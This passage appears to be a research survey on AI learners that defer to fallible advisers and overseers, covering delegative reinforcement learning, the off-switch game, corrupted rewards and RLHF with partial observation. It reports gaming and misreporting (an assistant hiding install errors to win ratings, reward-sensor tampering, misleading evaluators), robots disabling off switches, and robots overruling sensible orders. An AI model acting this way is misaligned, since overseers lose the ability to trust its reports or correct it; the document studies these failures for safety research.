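The true adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap. So if the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, no action that passes this test can lead into a trap.

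The method repeats the following steps:

1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, the learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and plans to follow the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. In each round, it takes the planned action if the action passes the safety test, and otherwise delegates.
3. After each round, it updates the probabilities of the hypotheses by Bayes' rule and discards any whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

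Suppose a learner has two equally likely hypotheses about an unfamiliar lever. Either the lever is the best choice and the adviser pulls it 20 per cent of the time, or it leads into a trap and the adviser never pulls it. The learner delegates to the adviser whenever it would otherwise try the lever. If the lever is good, the adviser takes five delegations on average to pull it, which rules out the trap. If the lever is bad, each delegation multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.8. After 21 delegations, the probability that it is good is below 1 per cent, and a learner with η = 0.01 gives up on it.

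Without the threshold, the learner could never rule out the good lever and might keep delegating indefinitely. But with it, the learner may discard the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1), or 5 per cent for six hypotheses and η = 0.01.

### The bounds on regret and delegation

Regret here is the expected value of the best policy minus that of the learner, on the scale from 0 to 1. If γ is close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that

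Regret < C × Ξ × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where Ξ = (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t̄ + 1))^(1/4)

C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t̄ measures how much harm recoverable mistakes can do. The learner's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of rounds it takes into account. Making the horizon 16 times as long halves the bound on the share of value lost.

For the number of delegations, D, the bound is

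P(D > K) ≤ C × (Ξ × (1 − γ)^(1/4) + (1/K) × (N⁶ × (ln N)³ × (1/ε + |A|)³ / (1 − γ))^(1/4))

The number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the horizon, except with a probability that shrinks as the horizon grows. A horizon 16 times as long allows about twice as many delegations, so the share of rounds in which the learner delegates falls to about an eighth of what it was.

The learner can stop asking because each delegation gives it information about which hypothesis is true. This information is on average at least proportional to ηε, and the learner's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε). Learning is slower when ε is small, meaning that the adviser rarely takes the best action. If 1/ε is much larger than the number of actions, dividing ε by 16 doubles the regret bound and allows about eight times as many delegations.

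The proof requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. The designer must also choose the horizon in advance, because η and T depend on it.

### From nearly optimal advisers to merely sane ones

Kosoy reached these conditions by weakening much stronger ones. In her earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the adviser knows the environment and the rewards, and the learner knows neither. The adviser is a "soft maximiser", who may take any action but is much more likely to take better ones. The adviser's precision must grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the horizon.

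In an example with the same three choices as the lever machine, this means the adviser takes the ruinous action with probability e^(−x), where x grows faster than t^(2/3). If x were exactly t^(2/3), an adviser with a horizon of 1,000 rounds would take the action with probability e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, in each round.

Tom, a commenter on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a soft maximiser takes every action with some positive probability, so it would sometimes enter traps and regret would grow in proportion to time. The reply was that this is true of a fixed adviser, but the theorem considers a different adviser for each horizon. The adviser is more careful when the horizon is longer, so the probability of entering a trap falls towards zero as the horizon grows. This answers the mathematical objection, but a human adviser does not become more careful because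 a program plans further ahead.

The essay's main theorem also implies that the adviser knows the true environment. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this unrealistic but argues that assuming some such knowledge is unavoidable. If an action is ruinous in one possible world and essential in another, and nothing distinguishes the two beforehand, no learner can guarantee a good result in both. In a variant, the adviser only has beliefs about the environment. If the learner treats those beliefs as well calibrated, it approaches the best policy given them, so its performance is limited by what the adviser knows.

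Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, let the learner see the rewards itself, so the adviser only had to avoid traps and sometimes take a nearly optimal action. In exchange, the result covered only finite tasks, and the bound on total loss over n rounds rose from order n^(2/3) to order n^(3/4).

A commenter, Michael Cohen, suspected that the result applied only to environments where a learner can always return to any state. He pointed to a step in the proof that excludes states the learner can't reach from the start. But this step does not exclude traps, because a learner can start outside a trap and reach one that it can't leave.

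### When the adviser becomes unreliable

A reliable adviser may become unreliable. Someone could sabotage the channel that carries the advice, or manipulate or replace the adviser. Kosoy calls the resulting situations corrupt states and assumes that neither the advice nor the reward signal is meaningful in these states.

The adviser needs to be sane only in uncorrupted states, but must never take an action there that could lead to a corrupt one. At least one nearly optimal action must also be certain to avoid corruption. The proof replaces all corrupt states with a single state that gives no reward and has no exit, so the learner avoids corruption as it would any other trap.

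*New paper* (2019), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, says she left this result out of the 2019 paper for lack of space. It explains that, under the assumptions, even the learner's own adviser cannot lead it into a corrupt state, and that the general protection from traps also covers harmful changes the learner might make to itself. But the protection depends on the adviser never taking a first step towards corruption, and the theorem gives the learner no way to recover once the adviser is corrupt.

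Kosoy acknowledged that the conditions were still unrealistic for people. The conditions also required that the adviser already be able to avoid every catastrophe, so the learner could not help with dangers the adviser could not handle.

### Catastrophes the adviser cannot prevent alone

If a disaster could happen at any moment, every delay is risky, and even a harmless-looking action can permanently lose value. A sane adviser would then have to take the best course from the start. The follow-up essay *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* relaxes this requirement by dividing uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. The adviser must still avoid every trap in safe states, but in dangerous states it may lose some long-term value at a limited rate, δ.

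In the essay's example, the only way to prevent a disaster is to enter and confirm the right code of n binary digits. Each keystroke carries a risk δ of disaster, and confirming a wrong code causes one immediately. The adviser doesn't know the code and types 0, 1 or "delete" at random, but can usually recognise a wrong code once it is entered. The adviser deletes a wrong code with probability 1 − δ and confirms the right one with probability ε.

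Suppose the code has 30 digits and δ is 1/30⁵, or about one in 24 million. The adviser would need about 2³⁰ keystrokes (roughly a billion) to find the code by chance, and a disaster would almost certainly happen first. Someone who knew the code could enter it in about 30 keystrokes, with a risk of disaster of about one in 800,000.

The learner doesn't know the code either, but each of its hypotheses specifies one candidate. It can type a candidate and then delegate to see whether the adviser confirms it, so an adviser who can recognise a solution but not find one can still guide the learner to it. But the bound on the learner's risk of disaster falls only slowly, as n^(−1/4), so the code has to become 16 times as long for the bound to halve.

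### Objections about the adviser's judgement

On the forum where Kosoy published these essays, readers questioned whether a person could meet even the weaker conditions. One objection was that a learner could create situations the adviser doesn't understand. For example, an adviser who knows nothing about nuclear reactors would never start building one, but if the learner is halfway through building one, the adviser may not know which next step is safe.

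She suggested that the adviser keep a written diary and always record the reasons for a complicated plan before starting it. A learner limited to what the adviser might do would then also have to write an explanation that the adviser could have written and would find convincing. She gave a similar answer to the worry that an adviser might not recognise a gadget as a self-replicating robot. The adviser would not build a device without understanding it, so the learner could not either.

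She accepted that the diary was not enough, because a learner could record every argument for a plan and none against it. The diary would then be misleading even though each sentence in it was acceptable. The proposal was also informal, and the theorems do not cover it.

Another reader asked about an adviser who enters a trap with a probability of one in a billion. She confirmed that the 2019 proof puts no limit on how likely the learner is to enter the same trap, because it assumes that the adviser's probability is exactly zero. She thought allowing a small probability far below ε would be straightforward, but had worked out the details only for zero.

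### What one slip can do

An invented example shows why the difference between zero and almost zero matters. One action is slightly faster than the alternatives but has a 1 per cent chance of ruining everything each time anyone takes it. The adviser would normally avoid it, but takes it once by mistake, and nothing bad happens.

Every hypothesis under which the action is unsafe assigns zero probability to the adviser taking it. When the adviser takes it by mistake, Bayes' rule therefore reduces the probability of those hypotheses to zero. The action is safe under all the remaining hypotheses, so the learner starts using it because it is faster. If each use carries a 1 per cent risk of ruin, as the adviser's did, the probability of ruin over 100 uses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

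The learner is unlikely to discover the danger from its own experience in time. If each use carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the learner has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 uses without one, and the first clear evidence of danger is the disaster. The adviser can't correct the learner either, because the learner has stopped delegating the choice.

A designer could include hypotheses in which the adviser sometimes slips. Suppose the adviser takes a good action 10 per cent of the time and a ruinous one 0.1 per cent of the time. Seeing the adviser take an action once without disaster would then favour "good" over "ruinous" by about 100 to 1. A learner that began with even odds would still give "ruinous" a probability of about 1 per cent, and with η = 0.001 it would delegate again. If the adviser took the action a second time without disaster, the odds would be about 10,000 to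 1 and the learner would discard the hypothesis that the action is ruinous. The safety test would also have to require that the adviser takes the action with a probability higher than that of a slip, instead of any probability above zero.

This again works only if the adviser's mistakes are independent of each other. In tasks where a learner's mistakes only waste time, it can discover an adviser's false belief by trying the alternatives, but here trying them risks irreversible harm.

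### Matching an imperfect adviser

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, require only that the learner do almost as well as the adviser, whom they call a mentor. The adviser need not always avoid disaster. In each round, the learner sees a situation x and either acts on its own or asks the adviser, who shows it what to do.

The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened yet. The probability of surviving all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, so the learner's regret is

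R = (product of the adviser's payoffs) − (product of the learner's payoffs)

The learner never sees these payoffs, because it sees only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It can learn about the payoffs only by asking.

To apply one answer to other situations, the learner needs some assumption about similarity. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if situations x and x′ are similar, doing in x what the adviser would do in x′ is almost as safe as doing what the adviser would do in x. The payoffs differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.

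The model also bases the adviser's policy only on variables the learner can see, so a missing variable cannot cause the learner to misread the advice.

### Why a few questions are not enough

Even with local generalization and an adviser who never causes a catastrophe, a learner that asks only a few questions is not guaranteed to be safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks falls to zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, and it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the adviser would have avoided.

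The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. The learner has to guess in every section it hasn't asked about.

For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L equal to 1, the wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 questions can learn the right action in at most a tenth of the sections, and will guess wrong in about half of the rest. Its average risk is only about 1 in 89,000 per round, but its chance of surviving all million rounds is about 0.001 per cent.

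The learner can do better if it knows that the adviser's policy belongs to a limited class. Plaut and colleagues require a class that a program could learn in an ordinary task, where catastrophes cannot happen. For some classes, they also require that the situations the learner meets are not too concentrated in a few places.

The learner gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight when the policy fails to predict the adviser's answer. It normally follows a policy chosen according to these weights, which makes wrong actions rare. But before acting, it checks whether the adviser has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks the adviser if not. This check limits how dangerous a wrong action can be.

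If n numbers describe a situation, the regret falls at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T. The number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T, so the share of rounds with a question approaches zero as T grows. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the regret bound requires a task eight times as long when n = 1 and about two million times as long when n = 10.

### What matching the adviser is worth

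The value of this guarantee depends on how safe the adviser is. An adviser with a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe per round has a probability of surviving 10,000 rounds of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. A learner that caused a catastrophe in the first round would have no chance of survival, but its regret would be only about 0.00005, because regret here is the difference between the two survival probabilities.

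| Adviser's risk per round | Chance of surviving 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 99% |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial if the adviser is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually. They argue that dangerous applications need an adviser who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application if no such adviser exists. Their bounds are still useful over shorter periods. The adviser with a 0.1 per cent risk per round avoids catastrophe for 100 rounds about 90 per cent of the time, so matching this adviser over that period would be a meaningful guarantee, if the learner could learn fast enough.

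Also, the adviser in the model can be imperfect in only one way, by having a bad fixed policy. It always gives the same answer in the same situation, so it can't take a dangerous action once by accident and avoid it afterwards. If its policy includes the action with a 1 per cent risk, the adviser in the benchmark takes that action every time the situation comes up. The adviser would then face the same 63 per cent chance of ruin over 100 uses as the learner, and the learner's regret would be zero.

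### Earning rewards as well as surviving

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing else. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the learner's total reward with the adviser's in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Both start from the same state, but each one's later states depend on its own actions. If the adviser takes a path that earns 1 point per round forever and the learner takes one that yields nothing, the learner's regret grows every round, even if it does the best still possible on that path.

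Plaut and colleagues show that a learner guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in their general model also earns nearly as much as the adviser. The learner never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One such definition counts drifting away from the states the adviser would reach as a catastrophe. They split the regret into a part from ending up in worse states than the adviser and a part from choosing worse actions in the states the learner is in, and both parts stay small.

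In this result, if n numbers describe the state, total regret and the number of questions over T rounds both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The average regret per round and the share of rounds with a question therefore fall toward zero as T grows, even if the task has infinitely many states and the learner can never start again. But with ten numbers the exponent is 21/22, which is hardly better than asking in every round. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the learner data beforehand so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

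They consider the method unready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and a plausible measure can be badly wrong. In their medical example, one X-ray shows a 3 mm spot and another shows a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer rises sharply above 3 mm, a learner that compares only sizes will treat two very different cases as nearly the same and apply the adviser's answer about the smaller spot to the larger one without asking.

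Kosoy's learner can do much better than its adviser, earning ten times as much in the lever example, but the adviser must never enter a trap. Plaut and colleagues drop that condition but promise only that the learner will come close to what the adviser would have earned.

### Avoiding what has never happened before

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also use a mentor's performance as the standard for an idealised learner, one that is pessimistic about what it doesn't know. They prove that the learner at least matches its mentor. They also prove that, with a probability the designer can set as high as desired, it causes no unprecedented event within a chosen class. The designer has to limit how complex the events in this class are, but doesn't have to say which of them are bad.

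This gives some protection against the slip in the earlier example, where the adviser took the dangerous action and survived. Kosoy's learner takes the adviser's action as proof that the action is safe. Here, the guarantee still covers the disaster if it belongs to the chosen class, because the disaster has not happened before. But if the adviser has already caused a certain kind of harm, the guarantee doesn't rule out a repetition.

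Plaut and colleagues note that reward guarantees in this line of work compare the learner with its mentor only from the learner's current position, so they don't account for the harm done by earlier mistakes. The calculations are also feasible only when the learner considers a very simple set of possible worlds, though Cohen and Hutter suggest that the idea could inspire practical approximations.

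## Human overseers who misjudge or see only part of what happened

An overseer is a person who can rate or correct an AI system's work, or switch the system off. Each of these actions is a form of advice, and an overseer can be wrong, like any other adviser. A mistaken overseer may stop a useful action or allow a harmful one. An overseer who sees only part of the work may give high ratings to work that only looks good, and a system trained on those ratings will learn to produce more of it.

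### Deferring to someone with an off switch

A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether this changes if the machine is unsure what people want.

In their model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a person. The robot tries to bring that person as much value as possible. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. Switching itself off has a value of 0.

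Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. An overseer who is never wrong allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring therefore beats acting only if e is below 0.4. The limit gets stricter as the robot becomes surer that the action is good:

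| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Deferring is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never better |

In each row, the overseer has to be wrong less often than the robot would be if it always acted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version of these results. With a perfect overseer, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. Sometimes people would want the robot not to defer. If a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool, giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and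 the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

Their overseer does not have a fixed error rate. The probability of allowing an action of value U is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is the mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable overseer. (In the robot-arm study described earlier, a larger β meant the opposite.) With β = 10, the overseer makes the wrong choice about 48 per cent of the time when 1 point is at stake, 27 per cent when 10 points are, and 0.7 per cent when 50 points are. This is the noisily optimal teacher from earlier, so the formula again leaves out firm false beliefs.

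If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here P(C) is the probability that the overseer overrules the robot's best guess, and E[π′(U)] is the average rate at which the overseer becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is the gain from the overseer's judgement. If the overseer is no more likely to allow good actions than bad ones, this term is zero and deferring can't help. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overruling were unrelated to the action's value, as when lightning cuts the power.

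Making a robot more uncertain makes it more willing to defer, but a robot that underrates its own knowledge brings people less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that, in their game, the robot can learn more about the action only from the overseer's decision. If it could learn from other sources, it might do better to disable the off switch first, gather the information and then decide for itself.

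*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a step in which the person first communicates a preference and the robot estimates the person's values from it. The robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, it avoids disabling the switch only if it is uncertain about its estimate. A learning method that produces a single best estimate, with no measure of how wrong it might be, could therefore make a robot unsafe even if the estimate is usually good.

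### Orders from people who make mistakes

The off-switch game has only one decision, but Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a long series of orders and learns from them what a person wants. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how long it takes and how much it costs. Only the person knows the weights. Like the overseer in the off-switch game, the person is noisily optimal.

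Milli and colleagues compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate the weights and then takes the action that looks best, even if the person ordered something else. They prove that the second robot never does worse on average if its model of the person is correct and it uses its average estimate of the weights. The two robots do equally well only if following every order is the best policy, which requires a person who never gives a bad order.

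Suppose the owner of such a robot asks for the umbrella on nine wet mornings and absent-mindedly asks for the sun hat on the tenth. The robot has learned from the first nine orders that the owner wants to stay dry, so it brings the umbrella. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is for the best available action. Departing from orders helps most when the owner makes many mistakes, but those mistakes also make the orders poorer evidence, so the robot takes longer to learn what the owner wants.

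These proofs assume that the robot's model is right, but the robot may misjudge how good an action is. In the off-switch example, suppose the overseer errs 20 per cent of the time and the robot believes there is a 0.95 probability that the action is good. It calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 7.5, so it acts. If the true probability is 0.6, acting is worth 2 and deferring 4, so the robot's overconfidence has led it to overrule the overseer when it needed correction.

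A robot may also not know about something the person cares about. Suppose it knows only the duration and fare of three routes, which take 10, 20 and 30 minutes and cost £1, £2 and £3. The person orders the 20-minute route because it has no stairs. Any weighting of time and money, even one that favours longer or more expensive trips, makes the first or third route best or rates all three equally. The robot therefore finds no preference that would make the second route the single best choice, and it overrules a sensible order.

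Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with ten possible actions. Robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed more often than they would have with the right model, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. If designers are unsure which features matter, it is therefore safer to include too many than too few.

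A robot can sometimes detect that features are missing. Milli and colleagues recommend estimating the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the orders so far most probable. After a single order, these weights will make that order look best, if any weights can. The robot can therefore obey the first ten orders and check whether the weights inferred from each order alone would have led it to the ordered action. If they often would not, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm those of robots with a complete set. The check assumes that a robot with a complete set rarely receives orders that no weights could justify.

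A wrong estimate of how often the person makes random errors also leaves the maximum-likelihood robot's choice of action unchanged, because it multiplies all the robot's weights by the same factor. But the robot has no such protection against mistakes that follow a pattern. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that designers should make robots lean towards obedience while their models of people remain poor.

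### Rewards that are false in certain situations

People can also guide a system by rating its work and training it to earn high ratings. If the errors in the ratings are random, more ratings will average them out. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied the harder case in which a reward is false every time the learner reaches a certain state. They model this with a corruption function C, which turns the true reward of a state s into the reward the learner observes:

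observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s))

The cause may be a supervisor whom the learner has misled, a fault in a sensor or a mistake in a program that calculates the reward. In one well-known case, a program trained on a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by going round in circles and hitting the same targets, and lost every race. In another example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. Returning to the shower would only confirm the false reading. (In Kosoy's corrupt states, the adviser's advice becomes meaningless too.)

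Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can't solve this problem in general. If any observed reward is compatible with any true reward, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible regret. For example, a robot observes a reward of 1 for standing in the shower and 1 for baking cakes. In one possible world, the true reward is 0 for the shower and 1 for the cakes, and in another these are swapped. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. If it chooses the shower with probability p, its expected loss is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so in at least one of them it loses at least 1/2, which is half the maximum possible loss of 1.

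A learner can do badly even when it knows that only a few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues made the problem easier by assuming that some states are certain to give true rewards, only a limited number of the others are corrupt, many states have high true rewards, and the learner can reach every state and stay there. They compared a learner that maximises the observed reward with one that treats it only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. With rewards between 0 and 1 and n states, both can lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step in the worst case, or 0.9 per step with ten states. The second learner allows for corruption but has no data to show which state is corrupt, so it may still settle in a corrupt state that looks best.

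The robot can observe the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues suggest "decoupled feedback", in which a learner can find out about a state's reward while in a different state. For example, a supervisor might evaluate a description of the shower while the robot is in the kitchen. If at most one of the places where the robot receives reports is corrupt, and reports received elsewhere are always true, then three reports about the shower from different places are enough for the majority to be right.

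### Raters who see only part of the work

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a program called a reward model learns from their choices to predict how good a response is. Developers then train the chatbot to give responses that score higher. When the chatbot also runs commands or reads web pages, the people rating it may see only the final message or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when raters see only part of an episode but the training method assumes they saw all of it.

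Let G(s) be the true total reward of an episode s. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log, and assigns a probability B(s′|o) to each episode s′ that might have produced it. To the rater, the episode appears to be worth the average

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o) × G(s′)

The rater usually prefers the episode that appears worth more, and makes fewer mistakes when the difference is large. If a given episode always produces the same observation, RLHF with enough comparisons learns G_obs and trains the system to maximise it.

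Lang and colleagues define two errors, each averaged over the episodes that a policy produces. The overestimation error is the amount by which an episode looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. They then define two failures in comparison with the truly best policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the overestimation error and looks better to the rater.
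- A policy shows overjustification if it reduces the underestimation error but has a lower true value.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the best policy is not the one that looks best, the policy RLHF selects must show at least one of these failures. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best one, so it must have a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error or both.

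In their main example, an assistant is supposed to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for programming graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, install CUDA openly so that the log records success or failure, or install it with a command that hides error messages. An episode is worth 11 if both installations succeed and 1 if the assistant stops after the drivers. It is worth −4 if CUDA visibly fails, and −5 if CUDA fails and the assistant hides it.

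Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. The rater therefore values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is lower than the true value of stopping but higher than the value of a visible failure.

| Policy | True value | Value as it appears to the rater |
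|---|---|---|
| Install openly | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The rater disapproves of hidden failures and suspects them half the time, but with these figures, open installation looks better only if the rater is more than 83 per cent sure that a log without a CUDA message hides a failure. In simulations, the trained assistant changed its behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicts.

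Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA installs correctly only 10 per cent of the time, and the rater is 90 per cent sure that a log showing only the drivers hides a failed CUDA installation. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 but appears to the rater to be worth −4.4. Trying to install CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better than a justified decision to stop. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving to a supervisor how much work they did last week, and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

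### When the training method knows what the rater saw

A designer who knew what the rater saw and believed could build this into the training method and use it to infer the true values that explain the ratings. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes identifies the right values and sometimes leaves several possibilities that no number of ratings can distinguish.

The CUDA example has this kind of ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by the rater's belief. If the rater considers both equally likely, the ratings fit a value of 11 for each, but they also fit 1 for an open success and 21 for a success with errors suppressed. Under the second pair of values, hiding errors would be worth 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8, and installing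 openly would be worth −1.5. A learner that adopted these values would hide errors even though it modelled the rater perfectly.

In general, the learner cannot detect a change to the episode values from the ratings if, for every observation, the change averages to zero under the rater's beliefs. The learner can still rule out some of these changes, because an episode's value must equal the sum of its states' rewards. Lang and colleagues call the remaining changes the ambiguity. In another of their examples, an assistant installs Python and then the NumPy package, and the ratings leave no ambiguity. When there is no ambiguity, a small mistake in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values.

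Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. In four settings, two for CUDA and two for NumPy, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A learner that allowed for what the rater saw found it in three. In the fourth, which uses the figures in the table above, the assistant still hid its errors. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings left some ambiguity there too. Modelling a rater can therefore work in small tasks where the rater's beliefs are known, but real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify.

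Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make this more realistic. People don't assign probabilities to every possible episode, so Lang and Forré represent an overseer's belief as a list of features and how strongly each seems to be present. The rating is then

rating = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (value of the feature)

One example comes from a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, but people approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A program with an accurate model of their beliefs could infer that grasping was good and that stopping in front of the ball was not.

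Suppose the only features are whether the hand grasps the ball and how many minutes it takes. An overseer watching videos gives 8 points to an attempt that seems to grasp the ball in two minutes, and 6 to one that seems to grasp it in four. The two extra minutes lower the score by 2 points, so each minute is worth −1 and grasping is worth 10. If the hand in the first video missed the ball, the program should score that attempt −2, although the overseer gave it 8.

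The calculation needs two videos that differ in the right way. If every attempt seemed to grasp the ball in two minutes, the overseer would give 8 each time, and the program couldn't calculate how much of the score was for grasping. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the feature lists of all real episodes are weighted sums of the lists the overseer believed in. The overseer can therefore be wrong about every video and still give the program enough information.

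But the program needs correct information about what the overseer believed, which features matter and what really happened. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of the overseer can replace an exact one, as long as it can express everything the exact one could. They propose building the broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model, and leave testing this theoretical proposal to future work.

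### Language models with mistaken supervisors

Experiments before 2025 showed that language models can learn to exploit an overseer's mistakes. Lang and Forré cite one in which a model changed a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that the evaluator believed a checklist was complete. In another, people had too little time or skill to check models' answers and computer programs, and the models misled them into thinking the work was better than it was.

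An overseer who can't see everything could ask the system what happened, but the system would have to learn to answer honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies this problem in a system that reports whether computer code is correct and receives feedback from an evaluator. The paper proves that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the system can learn, every sufficiently capable system will end up predicting the evaluator's judgement instead of reporting the truth.

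Suppose an evaluator always approves code with a certain kind of bug, which occurs in 10 per cent of programs, and judges everything else correctly. An honest system agrees with the evaluator 90 per cent of the time, while a system that predicts the evaluator's judgements agrees every time, so training favours the predictor. If the evaluator made mistakes at random, no system could predict them, and honesty would score as well as any other strategy. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, honest answers and predictions of the evaluator's judgements get the same score, so training may produce a system that starts giving false answers when it meets cases the evaluator would misjudge.

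An evaluator's expectations can have a similar effect. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* studies a partly informed judge who tries to tell which of two systems is better informed.

This 2026 paper points out that if rewards followed the judge's belief about which system was informed, a system could improve its chances by giving answers the judge was already inclined to accept. Suppose the judge thinks answer A is 70 per cent likely to be right and B 30 per cent. An informed system always gives the right answer, and an uninformed one picks A or B at random. If the judge initially thought a system equally likely to be informed or uninformed, the probability that it is informed becomes 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58 per cent, in the judge's view if it says A, and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 38 per cent, if it says B. A system that knows B is right would therefore reduce its chance of reward by saying so.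 In the paper's solution, the judge chooses which system to reward in a way that counteracts this incentive.

Researchers also study mistaken supervision by using a weaker AI model in place of the human overseer. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from the weak model's labels, and researchers then test it on questions with known answers. If the weak model scores 60 per cent and the strong model would score 90 per cent after training on correct labels, a strong model that scores 75 per cent after training on the weak model's labels has closed half the gap. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that earlier work found strong models could surpass their weak teachers. A common explanation is that the strong model already represents the task well, so the labels only need to show which of its abilities to use.

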